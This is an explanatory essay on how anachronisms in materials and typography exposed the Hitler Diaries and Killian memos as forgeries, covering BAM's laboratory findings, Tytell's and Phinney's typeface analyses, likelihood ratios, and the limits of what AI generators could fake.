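# Anachronisms as proof of forgery: the Hitler Diaries, the Killian memos and AI-generated documents

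## The two cases and how a claimed date can be disproved

Forensic document examination is the study of papers whose author, date or origin is contested, known as questioned or disputed documents. Much of the work concerns dates. Particular kinds of paper, thread and typeface, like official titles, came into use at some point, so a letter from 1934 cannot contain anything that nobody had until 1950. An anachronism is a feature that did not exist, or was not in use, at the date a document bears. It is one kind of tell, meaning any feature that reveals a forgery. A badly imitated signature is another kind.

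Anachronisms helped expose two of the best-known forgeries of the past half century, the Hitler Diaries in 1983 and the Killian memos in 2004. Both predate generators, the AI models that now produce text, images and files on request. Whether a generator would have prevented the forgers' mistakes depends on the kind of mistake, so it helps to distinguish the kinds of evidence first.

### The Hitler Diaries and the Killian memos

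On 22 April 1983 the Hamburg news magazine Stern announced that its reporter Gerd Heidemann had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. The magazine had paid 9.3 million marks for them, and German History in Documents and Images' *Stern Presents Hitler's Diaries (April 1983)* lists 62 volumes (sixty in the press release). According to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023), 27 television crews and more than 200 journalists attended the press conference on 25 April, and a special issue with extracts followed three days later. Many of the historians and journalists present did not believe Stern's claim. Josef Henke, an archivist at the West German Federal Archives, took home three volumes that night, which Stern had let him choose.

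In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, Henke describes how he and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage checked the contents independently of each other, while the federal criminal police and a federal materials-testing institute in Berlin examined the physical books. On 6 May, two weeks after the press release, the Archives announced that the diaries were forgeries. The paper, binding and ink did not come from the 1930s or early 1940s, and the entries drew heavily on a post-war edition of Hitler's speeches. Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia, confessed later that month. In July 1985 he and Heidemann, who had kept part of the money, were each sentenced to about four and a half years in prison.

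The Killian case involved only four memos, about George W. Bush's service as a pilot in the Texas Air National Guard. The CBS programme 60 Minutes Wednesday broadcast them on 8 September 2004, eight weeks before a presidential election. They were dated 1972 and 1973 and bore the name of Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, Bush's squadron commander, who had since died. One ordered Bush to report for a medical examination, and another complained of pressure to "sugar coat" his evaluation. CBS had only copies. Within hours bloggers pointed out that the lettering looked like a modern word processor's, and newspapers soon took up the question. On 22 September, as CBS News recounts, the network announced an independent panel under Richard Thornburgh, a former US Attorney General, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press. Peter Tytell, a New York examiner who specialised in typewriters,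 told the panel that the memos came from a computer. No forger has ever confessed, so the examiners' findings can't be checked against a confession, as they can for the Diaries.

### What an examiner can date

A document is authentic if it is what it purports to be. This is a narrower question than whether its contents are true, as *Background on Document Authentication*, an appendix to the CBS panel's report, explains. Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, thought the memos were fake but their contents were correct.

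The most common way to establish authenticity is to ask somebody who wrote the document or helped to prepare it. If that isn't possible, one can check its provenance, the history of where it came from and who held it. Ideally there is a chain of custody, a provenance with no gaps since the document's creation or discovery. CBS could not ask Killian, had found nobody else who knew how the memos came about, and had no chain of custody, so it had to rely on document examiners. Examiners compare a document with exemplars, which are samples of known origin such as undoubted signatures, and look for features with a known date of introduction.

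There is no direct way to measure the age of paper. Werthmann, a chemist at BAM, the Berlin institute that had tested the Diaries, noted in the 1987 lecture *Zur Altersbestimmung von Papieren* that radiocarbon dating has an error of more than fifty years and is therefore useless for modern sheets. The lecture describes an indirect method, which is to identify what the object is made of and then find out when each ingredient came into use. European papermakers used only rag fibres until the middle of the nineteenth century. Rosin sizing, which keeps ink from spreading, dates from 1806, while some synthetic sizes arrived only in the late 1950s. Ballpoint pens with oil-based paste went into production in the United States in 1946. Watermarks, printing processes, correction fluid and bookbinding thread can be dated in the same way.

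Very little material can be enough to disprove a date, as in one of Werthmann's cases. A prospective buyer had doubts about a violin offered as the work of Stradivari, who lived from 1644 to 1737, and brought in the paper label from inside it. The label measured a few square centimetres, and BAM could remove only a tiny sample. Microscopic examination revealed fibres of mechanically ground wood, which a Saxon weaver named Keller first produced in the 1840s.

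Writing machines also leave features that can be dated. An examiner can often identify a typewriter's make from its letter shapes, and occasionally its production series, if there are good samples to compare. The argument over the Killian memos began with proportional spacing, in which an "m" takes up more room than an "i". Most typewriters of the time gave every letter the same width.

Language and facts can also be dated. In the entry for 22 June 1934, the Diaries call Franz Gürtner "Reich and Prussian Minister of Justice", a title that Henke found had no official use before 16 October. The entry for 19 January 1934 mentions a law that was never issued. That error is also a serious sign of forgery, but it is not an anachronism, because a law that never existed has no date. The difference matters because a real diarist can be confused about legislation, but it is harder to see how he could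 have used a title almost four months early.

### Refuting a date and confirming one

Everything in a page written in 1934 must have existed in 1934, so a single feature that did not exist then proves that nobody wrote the page that year. But if everything in a page existed in 1934, somebody could still have written it later, because the paper and ink of 1934 went on existing afterwards, and so did knowledge of the year's events. A period-consistent document, one free of features that conflict with its claimed date, has survived an attempt to disprove that date. More features that fit mean more attempts survived, but a careful forger could still have produced them all.

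Many features of the Diaries were consistent with their claimed dates. BAM sampled seven materials from three volumes, including writing paper, cover board, sewing thread and a red seal cord. The fibres in the papers and the cord did not indicate any particular date. The mineral fillers in the paper were usual for the period, and the viscose in the binding gauze of two volumes was possible for the time. None of this was evidence of authenticity once the same volumes turned out to contain post-war materials.

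Stern had reason to think it had several clean results, meaning examinations that found no sign of forgery. In May 1982 police examiners in Rhineland-Palatinate concluded that sheets from Heidemann's collection seemed to be in Hitler's handwriting, and an American and a Swiss expert reached the same conclusion. Henke thought even then that this was not enough and sent nine sheets to the federal criminal police for tests of paper and ink, but Stern went to press before the results came.

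The weak point of the deduction is its middle step. To claim that something did not exist in 1934, somebody has to know that it existed nowhere in the world that year. The claim is safe for the Stradivari label, where the margin is a century, but the margin is smaller for the Diaries. All three volumes contained sewing thread made of Perlon, a synthetic fibre whose first German patent dates from June 1938. Nobody could have used it to bind a notebook in 1934, so the thread disproves that date. But pilot-scale production of fine Perlon thread began in 1940, so Werthmann calls its use in the volumes dated 1941 and 1943 only "unlikely", which counts against those dates without disproving them.

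Times New Roman, the typeface Tytell identified in the Killian memos, had been on the market since 1933, but by his account no office machine in 1972 could type it. That is a claim about every typewriter then available, and *Panel Observations Peter Tytell's Analysis of Typestyle Issues* records that the panel found his reasoning "credible and persuasive" but did not know for certain that he had covered every typestyle of the era. Tytell also argued that a Guard office was unlikely to have owned the expensive IBM machine that some of his colleagues had suggested. This argument from rarity may be a good one, but it does not rule the machine out, and to do that he had to turn to the shapes of the letters.

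Even conclusive evidence against a claimed date disproves only the claim that was tested. BAM once examined twelve bundles of orchestral parts for a supposedly unknown Schubert symphony to see whether they could be copies from the end of the nineteenth century. The paper contained optical brightener, a chemical that makes paper look whiter and glows bluish under ultraviolet light. Some pages were photocopies, and someone had covered mistakes with a correction fluid on sale since about 1970. BAM dated the sheets to the 1960s at the earliest. The finder then gave a new account of the parts' origin. The tests had disproved the first account, but they could not show whether the music was older than the paper.

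### Why copies are a special case

A document's original is the physical sheet that somebody first wrote or printed. A photocopy, fax, scan or photograph preserves the words, the facts mentioned and, roughly, the shapes of the letters. An anachronism in the words, facts or letter shapes disproves the claimed date just as it would in the original, so critics could make a case against the Killian memos without seeing the original sheets.

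Confirming that a document is authentic is harder with only a copy. Examiners cannot test the original ink and paper, and much of the fine detail of the handwriting is lost. Copying can also hide that a genuine signature was added to a text the signer never saw. A copy that shows no sign of forgery has therefore passed fewer tests, and ones that are easier for a forger to pass. Emily Will, one of the examiners CBS had engaged, told the panel that examiners very rarely find a document authentic. More often they report no indication that it is not authentic. An unqualified opinion based on copies would be rarer still.

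Poor copies also make it harder to disprove a claimed date, though less so. Tytell conceded that because copying and downloading had degraded the memos, his comparison of typefaces was "to some extent a subjective call".

### How much a clean result is worth

Most findings fall somewhere between refuting a date and having no bearing on it, and examiners need a way to grade them. American examiners have traditionally used phrases such as "strong probability", "probability" and "indications". The likelihood ratio makes the grading explicit. It is the number of times more probable a finding is if the document is genuine than if it is forged, or the reverse:

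likelihood ratio = P(finding, if genuine) ÷ P(finding, if forged)

*What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research on how to explain likelihood ratios, reports that the vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics consider them the logically correct framework. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes an effort to make this framework standard in nearly sixty European laboratories, usually with the ratio expressed in words.

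Suppose, to use invented figures, that 99% of genuine documents and 20% of forgeries pass a certain examination. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.20, or 4.95, in favour of genuineness. If generators improve until 90% of forgeries pass, the ratio drops to 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, and a pass is almost no evidence that a document is genuine.

To find the probability that the document is genuine, an examiner multiplies the ratio by the odds before the examination and converts the result to a probability. Those earlier odds depend on provenance and everything else known about the case. If they were even, a clean result at 4.95 to 1 gives a probability of about 83%, and one at 1.1 to 1 gives about 52%. If only one such document in ten is genuine, the same two results give about 35% and 11%. An examiner can multiply the ratios of several clean results together only if the tests are independent.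 The fibres, fillers and sizing of a sheet all come from one mill, so three clean results from them may be little stronger evidence than one.

Finding a tell has a different effect. With the same invented figures, a failed examination favours forgery by 80 to 1 at first (80% of forgeries fail, and 1% of genuine documents) and by 10 to 1 once generators have improved. The ratio falls that low only because genuine documents sometimes fail. No genuine document contains a material from after its date, so for a strict anachronism the 1% shrinks to the chance that the examiner has misidentified the feature or got its history wrong. The ratio is then very large whether most forgeries contain the feature or hardly any do. Better forgeries mean that such a tell is found less often, but it is still strong evidence when it is found. A merely rare feature, like Perlon in 1941, can lose force as forgeries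 improve, because genuine documents may contain it too.

Real figures for the share of forgeries that pass as genuine are hard to find because undetected forgeries can't be counted. Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries* reported in 1983 that most document analysts doubted any hoax on the scale of the Diaries had gone undiscovered, but added that they would not know if one had.

### What a generator produces

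The step from 20% to 90% assumed that generators help with whatever the examination looks at, which is often untrue. A generator produces text, images and other files, but not paper, ink or thread. It can write a story about a document's previous owners, but it cannot supply real ones. Historical records consist of materials, as Oliver Hahn, who heads the analysis of artefacts at BAM, points out, and BAM tests those materials.

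The two cases fall on different sides of this line. The Diaries were bound books, and a language model might have corrected Gürtner's title but could not have changed the thread. The Killian memos reached CBS, and then the public, as copies of short typed texts. A generator can produce an image of such a text, and a detector (software that judges whether a generator made an image or text) can examine only the file.

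## Laboratory tests of paper, thread and binding in the Hitler Diaries

Four materials exposed the Diaries as forgeries: the Perlon thread, an optical brightener in the writing paper, a type of wood pulp in the covers and polyester in the binding gauze. In *Alterungsbestimmungen von Papier und der Nachweis von Fälschungen*, the printed text of the 1987 lecture, Werthmann explains how BAM identified each material and what date it implied. This first-hand account is little more than a page long. Journalists' accounts are longer and differ from it in ways that affect how strong the evidence looks.

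### From the first sheets to the announcement

Laboratory testing began long before the public, or even the Federal Archives, had heard of any diaries. On 6 July 1982 the Archives sent the nine sheets from Heidemann's collection to the federal criminal police in Wiesbaden, with authentic documents for comparison. The tests took longer than expected. Henke recalls that on 28 March 1983 he, Oldenhage and Heidemann went to see the police expert, Louis Ferdinand Werner, who told them that at least one of the sheets might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime. Before committing himself, Werner wanted the opinion of a paper chemist at the chemical company Bayer, a recognised authority on dating papers of this kind.

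Heidemann therefore heard about the whiteners in person, twenty-five days before Stern's press release, although the warning was provisional and concerned loose sheets. The journalist Robert Harris writes in *Selling Hitler* that another examiner, Arnold Rentz, had tested two diary pages, and that neither his tests nor those of the police had shown the Diaries' paper to be from the wrong period. Rentz and the police had both found, however, that other items from the same supplier were forgeries. Stern included Rentz's reports on the diary pages in its press kit but left out his finding on a telegram. On 8 April, eleven days after Werner's warning, Stern's representatives had also falsely told Hugh Trevor-Roper, a British historian inspecting the volumes for The Times, that chemical tests had shown the paper to come from the right period.

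The work went much faster once the Archives had bound volumes. On 26 April the economics minister agreed to bring in BAM. By 2 May, according to Harris, the Archives could give Stern's lawyer preliminary findings of Perlon in all three volumes, polyester in the binding of one, and fluorescent material in the paper. Two days later Stern sent eleven more volumes to a forensic laboratory in St Gallen, Switzerland, and four to the Archives for a check of their contents. The Archives announced the forgery on 6 May. The forensic scientist Julius Grant tested two other volumes for the Sunday Times, which had bought the British rights, and found post-war whitener in them within five hours.

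The Wiesbaden laboratory had the loose sheets for almost nine months without reaching a firm conclusion, while testing the bound volumes took ten days. Part of the reason must be that a bound book offers more to test. Three of BAM's four findings came from the thread, gauze and cover board, which loose sheets don't have.

Two laboratories tested the three volumes, and it is not always clear which found what. A Reuters report of the announcement, The Press' *Diaries ‘forgeries’* (1983), mentions only the criminal police, whereas BAM counts the Diaries among the forgeries its own scientists exposed. Henke credits both. A finding missing from Werthmann's account may still be real, because it could have come from the police report.

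### Four findings in three volumes

BAM was allowed to take only very small samples. The 1941 volume was a special one about the flight to Britain of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy. BAM also sampled the endpapers and the paper of the closure. None of the fibres or fillers in the papers and the seal cord indicated a particular date, but the other results were more informative.

Brighteners are the easiest to look for, because the examiner needs only an ultraviolet lamp and does not have to cut anything. The writing paper glowed weakly in the 1934 volume and strongly in the other two. (The printed lecture gives the year of the last volume as 1945 here, apparently by mistake.) A glow alone does not prove a post-war date. Chemists knew of fluorescent natural substances such as aesculin before 1930, but these had no industrial importance because they washed out, faded in light and did not bind to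 cellulose fibres. Other brighteners were added to soaps and detergents early on.

The earliest paper pulp brightener in Werthmann's account is a synthetic one called Ultrasan, which was first described in 1941 and probably used in pulp only in laboratory trials at first. Around the same time, R. Michel described the stilbene compounds that form the basis of modern paper brighteners, but for use on cotton, linen and rayon. Werthmann dates the start of industrial use in paper to after 1945, based on Wisso Weiß's chronology of paper history. Elsewhere in the lecture, Werthmann places large-scale production in the 1950s.

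Kally and Windhaber (1960), in *The Criminological Aspects of Paper*, a handbook text by two West German police officials, describe the two main ways mills turn wood into paper, which help explain the finding in the cover boards. A mill can grind the wood, which leaves in the lignin that hardens wood and yellows cheap paper, or boil it with chemicals that dissolve the lignin and leave nearly pure cellulose. A cubic metre of fir, about 400 kilograms, yields 240 to 280 kilograms of pulp when ground but only 120 to 145 when boiled. To make semi-chemical pulp, a compromise between the two, the mill boils the wood more gently and then breaks it up mechanically.

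BAM's microscopic examination found semi-chemical fibres from both hardwood and softwood in the boards of the 1934 and 1941 volumes. Researchers in Europe, America and Russia had described such pulps in the 1920s and 1930s, but only from laboratory experiments and pilot runs. Germany began developing the process in 1938 and did not reach industrial production until the middle or end of the 1950s. Werthmann concludes that the boards could not date from 1934 or 1941.

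BAM identified the sewing thread in all three volumes as a fine grade of polyamide 6, the material sold in Germany as Perlon. It examined the thread under a microscope, tried to dissolve it in different liquids, measured its melting point and used infrared spectroscopy, which identifies the chemical bonds in a substance by how it absorbs infrared light. Several tests are useful here because nylon, a close chemical relative, looks similar but melts at a higher temperature.

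The binding gauze of the 1934 and 1943 volumes was ordinary viscose, but the 1941 volume's gauze was a mixture of viscose and polyester. According to the technical literature Werthmann consulted, this polyester was first tested in a laboratory in England in 1941, and production began in North Yorkshire in 1953. For the claimed date to be correct, a German bookbinder would have had to obtain an experimental British fibre during the war, in the same year it was first tested.

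| Material | Volumes | Earliest trials, description or patent | Larger-scale production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical brightener in writing paper | 1934 (weak), 1941, 1943 | 1941, for paper pulp | after 1945 |
| Semi-chemical pulp in cover boards | 1934, 1941 | 1920s and 1930s | mid to late 1950s |
| Perlon sewing thread | 1934, 1941, 1943 | patent of June 1938 | pilot scale from 1940 |
| Polyester in binding gauze | 1941 | 1941, in England | 1953 |

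The samples were too small for BAM to analyse the sizing, dyes and other ingredients of the paper. With larger samples, it could probably have learned more about the brightener, since chemists can isolate such substances and sometimes date them more closely by type. Werthmann thought the four findings were enough.

### Laboratory, patent and factory dates

A laboratory date marks the first time anybody had the material, perhaps only a few grams of it. A patent shows that an inventor knew how to make it by then, but patented products often reach the market years later, or never. Ordinary goods contain a material only once a factory produces it in quantity. If a document contains a material first made after the document's claimed date, that date is impossible. If the claimed date falls between the first laboratory trials and factory production, it is possible, but its likelihood depends on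 the object. A chemist might bind a notebook with thread from his own trial run. Kujau wrote the Diaries in cheap notebooks from East Berlin, and manufacturers of such notebooks buy thread and board in bulk, so they are unlikely to use a material before factories produce it.

BAM now says that forgeries "can always be reliably detected" if some of their materials were not available at the alleged date, which usually means they were not yet on the market. In one of its later cases, a watercolour attributed to the Russian artist Natalia Goncharova, supposedly from the 1920s, contained heliogen blue, a synthetic colour first sold in 1935.

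An ingredient or process can exist decades before the product that uses it becomes available, as the supposed Schubert symphony shows. To analyse the white correction fluid on the sheets, BAM removed some of it with cotton wool soaked in a solvent. The pigment was rutile, a crystal form of titanium dioxide that chemists first produced in 1941, and the binder was a plastic from the 1930s. These ingredients alone would date the fluid to 1941 at the earliest, but the finished product did not go on sale until almost thirty years later. Similarly, work on the copying process used for the photocopied pages began in the United States in about 1935, but the first such machine in Germany, at a bank in Düsseldorf, dates from 1961.

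This made no difference to the main question about the Schubert parts, because nobody in the nineteenth century had optical brighteners, rutile or photocopiers, even in a laboratory. Only BAM's positive estimate of the parts' age depended on when the products reached German buyers. The Stradivari label was not affected either. Kally and Windhaber had already pointed out that the date when ground wood was invented, which they give as 1843, would be useful for testing the age of documents.

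The Diaries are a harder case because chemists were developing these materials between 1934 and 1943. For that reason, Werner wanted to consult somebody who knew production dates, and Stern, after hearing the preliminary results, began looking for earlier dates. According to Harris, Stern's publisher, Henri Nannen, spent a night reading chemistry books and found a pre-war entry for a substance called "blankit". A contact at Bayer told a colleague that a whitener called Blankophor might have been in experimental use in the 1930s. Heidemann set off for an old printing works in Bavaria, hoping to find pre-war paper that contained whitener.

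This search was aimed at a real gap in the argument, although Harris makes fun of it. If Heidemann had found such paper, the brightener would have become weaker evidence, but he would still have needed to explain the polyester and the boards.

Thread, gauze and boards date the binding of a book, and somebody could have rebound genuine pages after the war, although this is a weak explanation. The violin presents the same difficulty, since a false label can end up in an old instrument. Werthmann therefore concluded that the label was certainly not from Stradivari's time and that the violin was "presumably" not either. In the Diaries, the brightener counts against the rebinding explanation because it was in the paper that carried the writing. This made it the most important of the four findings, though also the most open to argument, and Stern was right to concentrate on it.

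### Why the 1943 volume is the hardest case

The four findings are stronger evidence against some of the three volumes than others. The year 1934 is before both the Perlon patent and the first known brightener for paper. The polyester in the 1941 volume practically rules out that date. But the 1943 volume had ordinary viscose gauze, and Werthmann reports no semi-chemical pulp in its boards. That leaves brightened paper and Perlon thread, which both existed in some form by 1943, so strictly speaking neither is an anachronism for this volume. Pilot production of the thread had begun in 1940, and Harris dates the start of bulk manufacture to 1943.

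Together, the thread and the paper are still strong evidence. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that one in a hundred notebooks made in 1943 had Perlon thread and one in a hundred had brightened paper. If the two were independent, one in ten thousand would have had both. If one in five notebooks available to a forger around 1980 had both, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.0001, or 2,000 to 1 in favour of forgery.

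The assumption of independence could be wrong, since a workshop with access to one new material might well have had access to the other. But that would suggest a special, experimental product, and by Harris's account the paper was of poor quality. The 1943 volume also came from the same source as the other two. Once those were shown to be forgeries, anyone defending the 1943 volume would have had to explain how a genuine diary had got in among them.

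Werthmann's wording is not quite consistent. It treats Perlon thread in 1941 as only "unlikely" but the boards of the same year as certainly false, although both Perlon and semi-chemical pulp had gone through pilot runs by then. The difference is defensible, because industrial production of the pulp was still about fifteen years away and it is hard to see why anyone would have used an experimental material for a notebook cover. But this defence relies on a judgement about how manufacturers behave as well as on the chemistry.

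### How popular accounts changed the findings

Popular accounts tend to replace such judgements with a single year. Crime Library's *Literary Forensics* says the whitener had been used in paper only since 1954, and Harris reports that it had not existed before 1955. Either year could be right for one particular product, and the Bayer chemist whom Werner wanted to consult may have supplied the year, but both are too late for brighteners in general, which Werthmann traces back to 1941 even for paper pulp. BAM had too little material to analyse the paper's ingredients and gives no exact year. This does not change the conclusion about the Diaries, but a reader who knew only the popular version might think that a single earlier sample of whitener would overturn it.

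Accounts also differ on where the polyester was found. Harris's account of the final results and many retellings place it in the red threads attached to the seals, and Crime Library says the post-war material was there. Werthmann found the polyester in the binding gauze of the 1941 volume and lists the fibres of the red cord among those that gave no date. Harris also places it in the binding when he describes the preliminary results of 2 May. First-hand evidence exists only for the gauze. The police may have found some polyester in the seals as well, or somebody may have confused the two materials.

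Harris also describes the paper as a mixture of coniferous wood, grass and "foliage", an odd material for paper. "Foliage" is probably a mistranslation of *Laubholz*, the German word for hardwood, since *Laub* alone means foliage. The hardwood and softwood pulps Werthmann reported were in the cover boards, so this detail too may describe the boards rather than the paper.

Other findings appear in Harris but not in Werthmann, and probably come from the police. According to Harris, the laboratories found four kinds of ink, all of them common in West German artists' shops and none matching an ink known to have been in wide use during the war. Crime Library makes the stronger claim that the ink "had not been available" at the time, which would make a date of 1941 impossible rather than just improbable. Henke confirms that the two agencies judged the ink not to be from the 1930s or early 1940s,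 but does not explain how they knew.

The labels on the covers were typed on a machine from the right period, an Adler Klein II, which was made between 1925 and 1934. But the labels on the 1934 and 1941 volumes, supposedly typed seven years apart, showed no difference in the wear of the type. The examiners concluded that somebody had typed them in quick succession. The matching wear is a sign of forgery but not an anachronism, and detecting it required comparing two volumes. Harris is again the source, and neither Werthmann nor Henke mentions the labels.

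### The reported chloride test

The materials show only the earliest date at which the books could have been made, so they cannot distinguish a forgery of 1960 from one of 1982. To date the writing more closely, popular accounts rely on an ink test. Harris reports that scientists measured "the evaporation of chloride" and established that the forger had written the Hess volume within the previous two years and the 1943 volume within the previous twelve months. Crime Library applies the twelve-month figure to the documents as a whole and says the test "proved" it.

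It is uncertain whether the police tested the ink for the "evaporation" of chloride. Neither Werthmann nor Henke mentions such a test, and Werthmann describes no ink analysis at all. The description is also chemically strange, since chloride in ink is normally part of a salt, and salts do not evaporate from paper. Examiners did know a test based on chloride migration, the gradual spread of chloride from the ink line into the surrounding paper. Chemists had studied the ageing of iron-gall inks, made from iron salts and tannin, in detail between 1920 and 1940. Perhaps the police used some form of the migration test and "evaporation" is a garbled name for it, but without their report this is a guess.

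Harris's dates are compatible with what is known about the forgery. Kujau wrote nearly all the volumes between 1981 and 1983. Handwriting examiners were working on a page from the Hess volume in the spring of 1982, so the volume was at least about a year old when the laboratories received it. That age fits the two-year limit and makes Crime Library's single year doubtful. But agreement with a later confession does not establish how accurate the test was, and no first-hand source gives its margin of error. The case against the Diaries did not need the test, because the polyester gauze rules out 1941 whether the forger worked in 1960 or 1982.

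## Typeface and spacing in the Killian memos

The public saw only copies of the Killian memos, so nobody could test their paper or ink as BAM had tested the Diaries. Critics and defenders argued about the lettering instead. Tytell identified the typeface as Times New Roman, which was about forty years old by 1972, so the dispute was over whether any machine in a Texas Air National Guard office could have printed it with the memos' spacing.

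### The first arguments and their mistakes

On 9 September 2004, the day after the broadcast, the conservative blog Power Line repeated an argument from an internet forum that the memos were forgeries because they had proportional spacing, while typewriters of 1972 gave every letter the same width. Readers pointed out that IBM had sold a proportional typewriter, the Executive, and also the Selectric Composer, a small typesetting machine that looked like a typewriter. Another reader remembered proportional type on the ordinary Selectric. Andy Devlin, who had repaired IBM office machines from 1973 to 1982, replied that the Selectric had only single-width type, and that the Composer was an expensive machine normally found in printing departments.

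The small raised "th" in "187th" caused similar confusion. A former navy typist told Power Line that no typewriter in common use in 1973 had a key for it. Design Observer's *Font Forensics, Or Whether George W. Bush Is Hiding Something* (2004) quotes John Collins of the font company Bitstream, who thought that even a word processor of the time could not have produced it. CBS replied effectively on 10 September, when its evening news showed an already public page from Bush's service record, typed in 1968, that contained a small "th".

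Neither feature was an anachronism when described that broadly. Proportional spacing was at most unusual. The Washington Post found none in more than 100 records from the Texas Air National Guard, but defenders of the memos found it in other military papers of the period, according to Mahablog's *Mary Mapes and the Killian Memos* (2005). Showing more than that required comparing particular letters and widths.

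### Tytell's elimination

Tytell came from a New York family that repaired typewriters, and by 2004 he had been examining documents for more than thirty years. According to a passage of the panel's report in SMU's *The CBS Killian Memos*, he downloaded the memos out of curiosity on 9 September and told CBS the next day that they were in Times New Roman. He later tested that first impression through the full elimination in *Peter Tytell's Analysis of Typestyle Issues*.

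He began with the page from 1968. He told the panel that he had recognised its "th" "within 5 seconds" as that of an Olympia manual typewriter, the only machine of the early 1970s he knew of that had such a key as standard. To check, he typed the same passage on an Olympia built in 1975 and compared the two. The Olympia's "th" is underlined and rises no higher than the number before it, whereas the "th" in the memo of 4 May 1972 has no underline and rises well above the number. CBS had therefore defended the memos with a page from a machine that could not have typed them. Knox, Killian's former secretary, said that she had used an Olympia manual.

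The Olympia manual typewriter also gave every letter the same width, and its 3, 4 and 7 had distinctive shapes that don't match those in the memo of 1 August 1972. Olympia also made an electric model with proportional spacing. Tytell acknowledged that somebody could have soldered a "th" key onto one, but this would have taken several steps, and the key would have been very hard to align.

He then ruled out single-width machines. Because the memos' letters have serifs, the small feet visible on the capital "M", he also ruled out every proportional typeface without them. He looked for a match among the proportional typefaces with serifs in the Haas Atlas, a compendium of typewriter faces that he considered a key resource, and found none.

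IBM alone offered 18 proportional typestyles in 1971 and 1972. Tytell charted the memos' most distinctive characters ("M", "W", "G", "4", "5" and the raised "th") and compared them with IBM's styles. None matched the memos' "M", "W" and "5". The panel's summary attributes these styles to the Selectric, which conflicts with what Devlin told Power Line and is probably a mistake for the Executive. This does not affect the result, because Tytell also checked the two Executive models in use at the time and found no match.

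That left the Selectric Composer, which several of his colleagues had publicly suggested as the source. Its Baskerville, Aldine Roman and Journal Roman typefaces were easy to exclude because their "J" drops below the line, unlike the memos' "J". Press Roman, which Devroye's *IBM Composer* lists as an imitation of Times Roman, was a much better candidate. Tytell enlarged the letters three times and found that Press Roman's "M" and "W" were much narrower than the memos', the opening of its "G" was much wider, and its slash was longer and steeper. The width of the "H" and the length of the leg on the "R" also differed. In the characters he charted, Microsoft Word's Times New Roman resembled the memos' type.

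Two of the memos' characters would also have been hard to produce on a Composer. None of its typefaces had a raised "th" as standard, and the "#" in the memo of 4 May was available only in Copperplate Gothic, a capitals-only typeface for bills, which looks nothing like the type in the memos. Tytell said an office could have had both characters welded on, but that this would have been "highly inconvenient". He concluded that the memos probably did not come from a Composer. He said that until desktop publishing arrived in the 1980s, only typesetting machines and other equipment too large for a table carried Times New Roman. He therefore concluded that the memos must have come from a computer.

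Tytell's process of elimination justifies "must" rather than "probably" only if his list of candidates was complete. The panel reasonably cautioned that he might not have accounted for every typestyle. The Haas Atlas omits the Composer, the closest candidate, evidently because its compilers thought it too much like a word processor, and other machines could be missing too. But Tytell also had a positive match with Times, which makes the gap less serious, since an overlooked typewriter face would have to resemble Times more closely than IBM's own imitation did. The panel left the question open, and Phinney points out that CBS had never asked it to decide whether the memos were authentic.

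### Phinney's argument from line endings

Thomas Phinney, who managed font technology at Adobe, examined the memos in his own time. He distrusted arguments based on letter shapes because faxing and then scanning had degraded the memos, and the files CBS posted had only about 120 dots per inch. In CreativePro's *The Digital Dish*, a 2004 interview, he says copying hardly affects where each line ends relative to the lines above and below it.

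The length of a line is the sum of the widths of its letters and spaces. Every proportional font has its own set of widths, so the same text produces a different ragged right edge in each. A fax machine can blur every letter and a copier can shrink the whole page, but a line that reached two letters further than its neighbour will still do so. With enough lines, an analyst can identify the set of widths from the relative line lengths, and the four memos together had enough.

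Printers measure letter widths against the em, which equals the type size, so an em in 12-point type is 12 points (a point is 1/72 inch). Digital versions of Times inherited their widths from older typesetting machines that divided the em into 18 units. Common letters are 5 to 17 of these units wide. The Composer's letters were 3 to 9 of its own units wide. Kutilek explains in *Reviving the IBM Selectric Composer Fonts* that IBM kept each letter's width in units the same in every typeface and changed only the size of the unit, which had three settings. At the largest setting, a unit was exactly one point.

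In 12-point type, an em was twelve Composer units wide, and the widest possible letter was nine units, or three quarters of an em. Phinney later shortened the comparison to an 18-unit system against a 9-unit one, which can give the impression that an em was nine Composer units wide.

The letter "s" shows how the difference builds up. In digital Times it is 7/18 of an em wide, or 4.67 points at 12-point size. The Composer could give it either 4 or 5 points, and IBM had assigned it 4, so each "s" is 0.67 points narrower than in digital Times. At 120 dots to the inch, this is about one dot, which nobody could see in a blurred copy. But if a line has ten of them and nothing else makes up the difference, it ends 6.7 points (eleven dots) earlier, which is more than the width of an "n".

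In practice some letters gain width and others lose it, so the errors partly cancel out. A "t" is wider on the Composer than in Times, for example. Adding up the letters of three words shows the effect:

| Word | Digital Times, 12 point | Composer, largest setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| that | 18.0 points | 19 points | +1.0 |
| Bush | 24.7 points | 23 points | −1.7 |
| MEMORANDUM | 90.7 points | 82 points | −8.7 |

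"Bush" is 1.37 times as long as "that" in Times and 1.21 times as long on the Composer at any type size, so changing the size does not make the two match. For the same reason, the method still works on enlarged or reduced copies.

"MEMORANDUM" loses so much width because it has three "M"s. An "M" in Times is 10.7 points wide, and the Composer could make it no wider than 9. This limit also explains the narrow "M" and "W" that Tytell noticed, so his observation about those two letters and Phinney's about widths are not fully independent evidence. The "G", the "R" and the slash are additional evidence.

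Besides doing the arithmetic, Phinney made a digital font with the Composer's widths and set the memos' text in it. Some lines came out too long and others too short, and the line endings formed a different pattern from those in the memos. Digital Times matched closely. One simulated font was enough to test every typeface on the Composer, since they all had the same widths. He did not simulate the Executive, but its letters came in only four or five widths, and its most Times-like typeface was much wider than Times.

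The Composer was closer to Times than this may suggest. According to Kutilek, IBM's engineers used Times as their only model when they set the widths. In *The Widest Letters*, a discussion on a typographers' forum, Savard compared the Composer's widths with those of Times on Monotype typesetting machines and found roughly the same proportions except in "m", "M" and "W". When Phinney replied that rounding Times to the Composer's widths gave an "awful" result, Savard questioned his arithmetic, because Press Roman seemed to be very nearly Times rounded in that way. Although the Monotype widths differ slightly from those of digital Times, and the comparison therefore does not refute Phinney's test, it does mean that a few short lines would not be enough to tell the Composer's type from Times.

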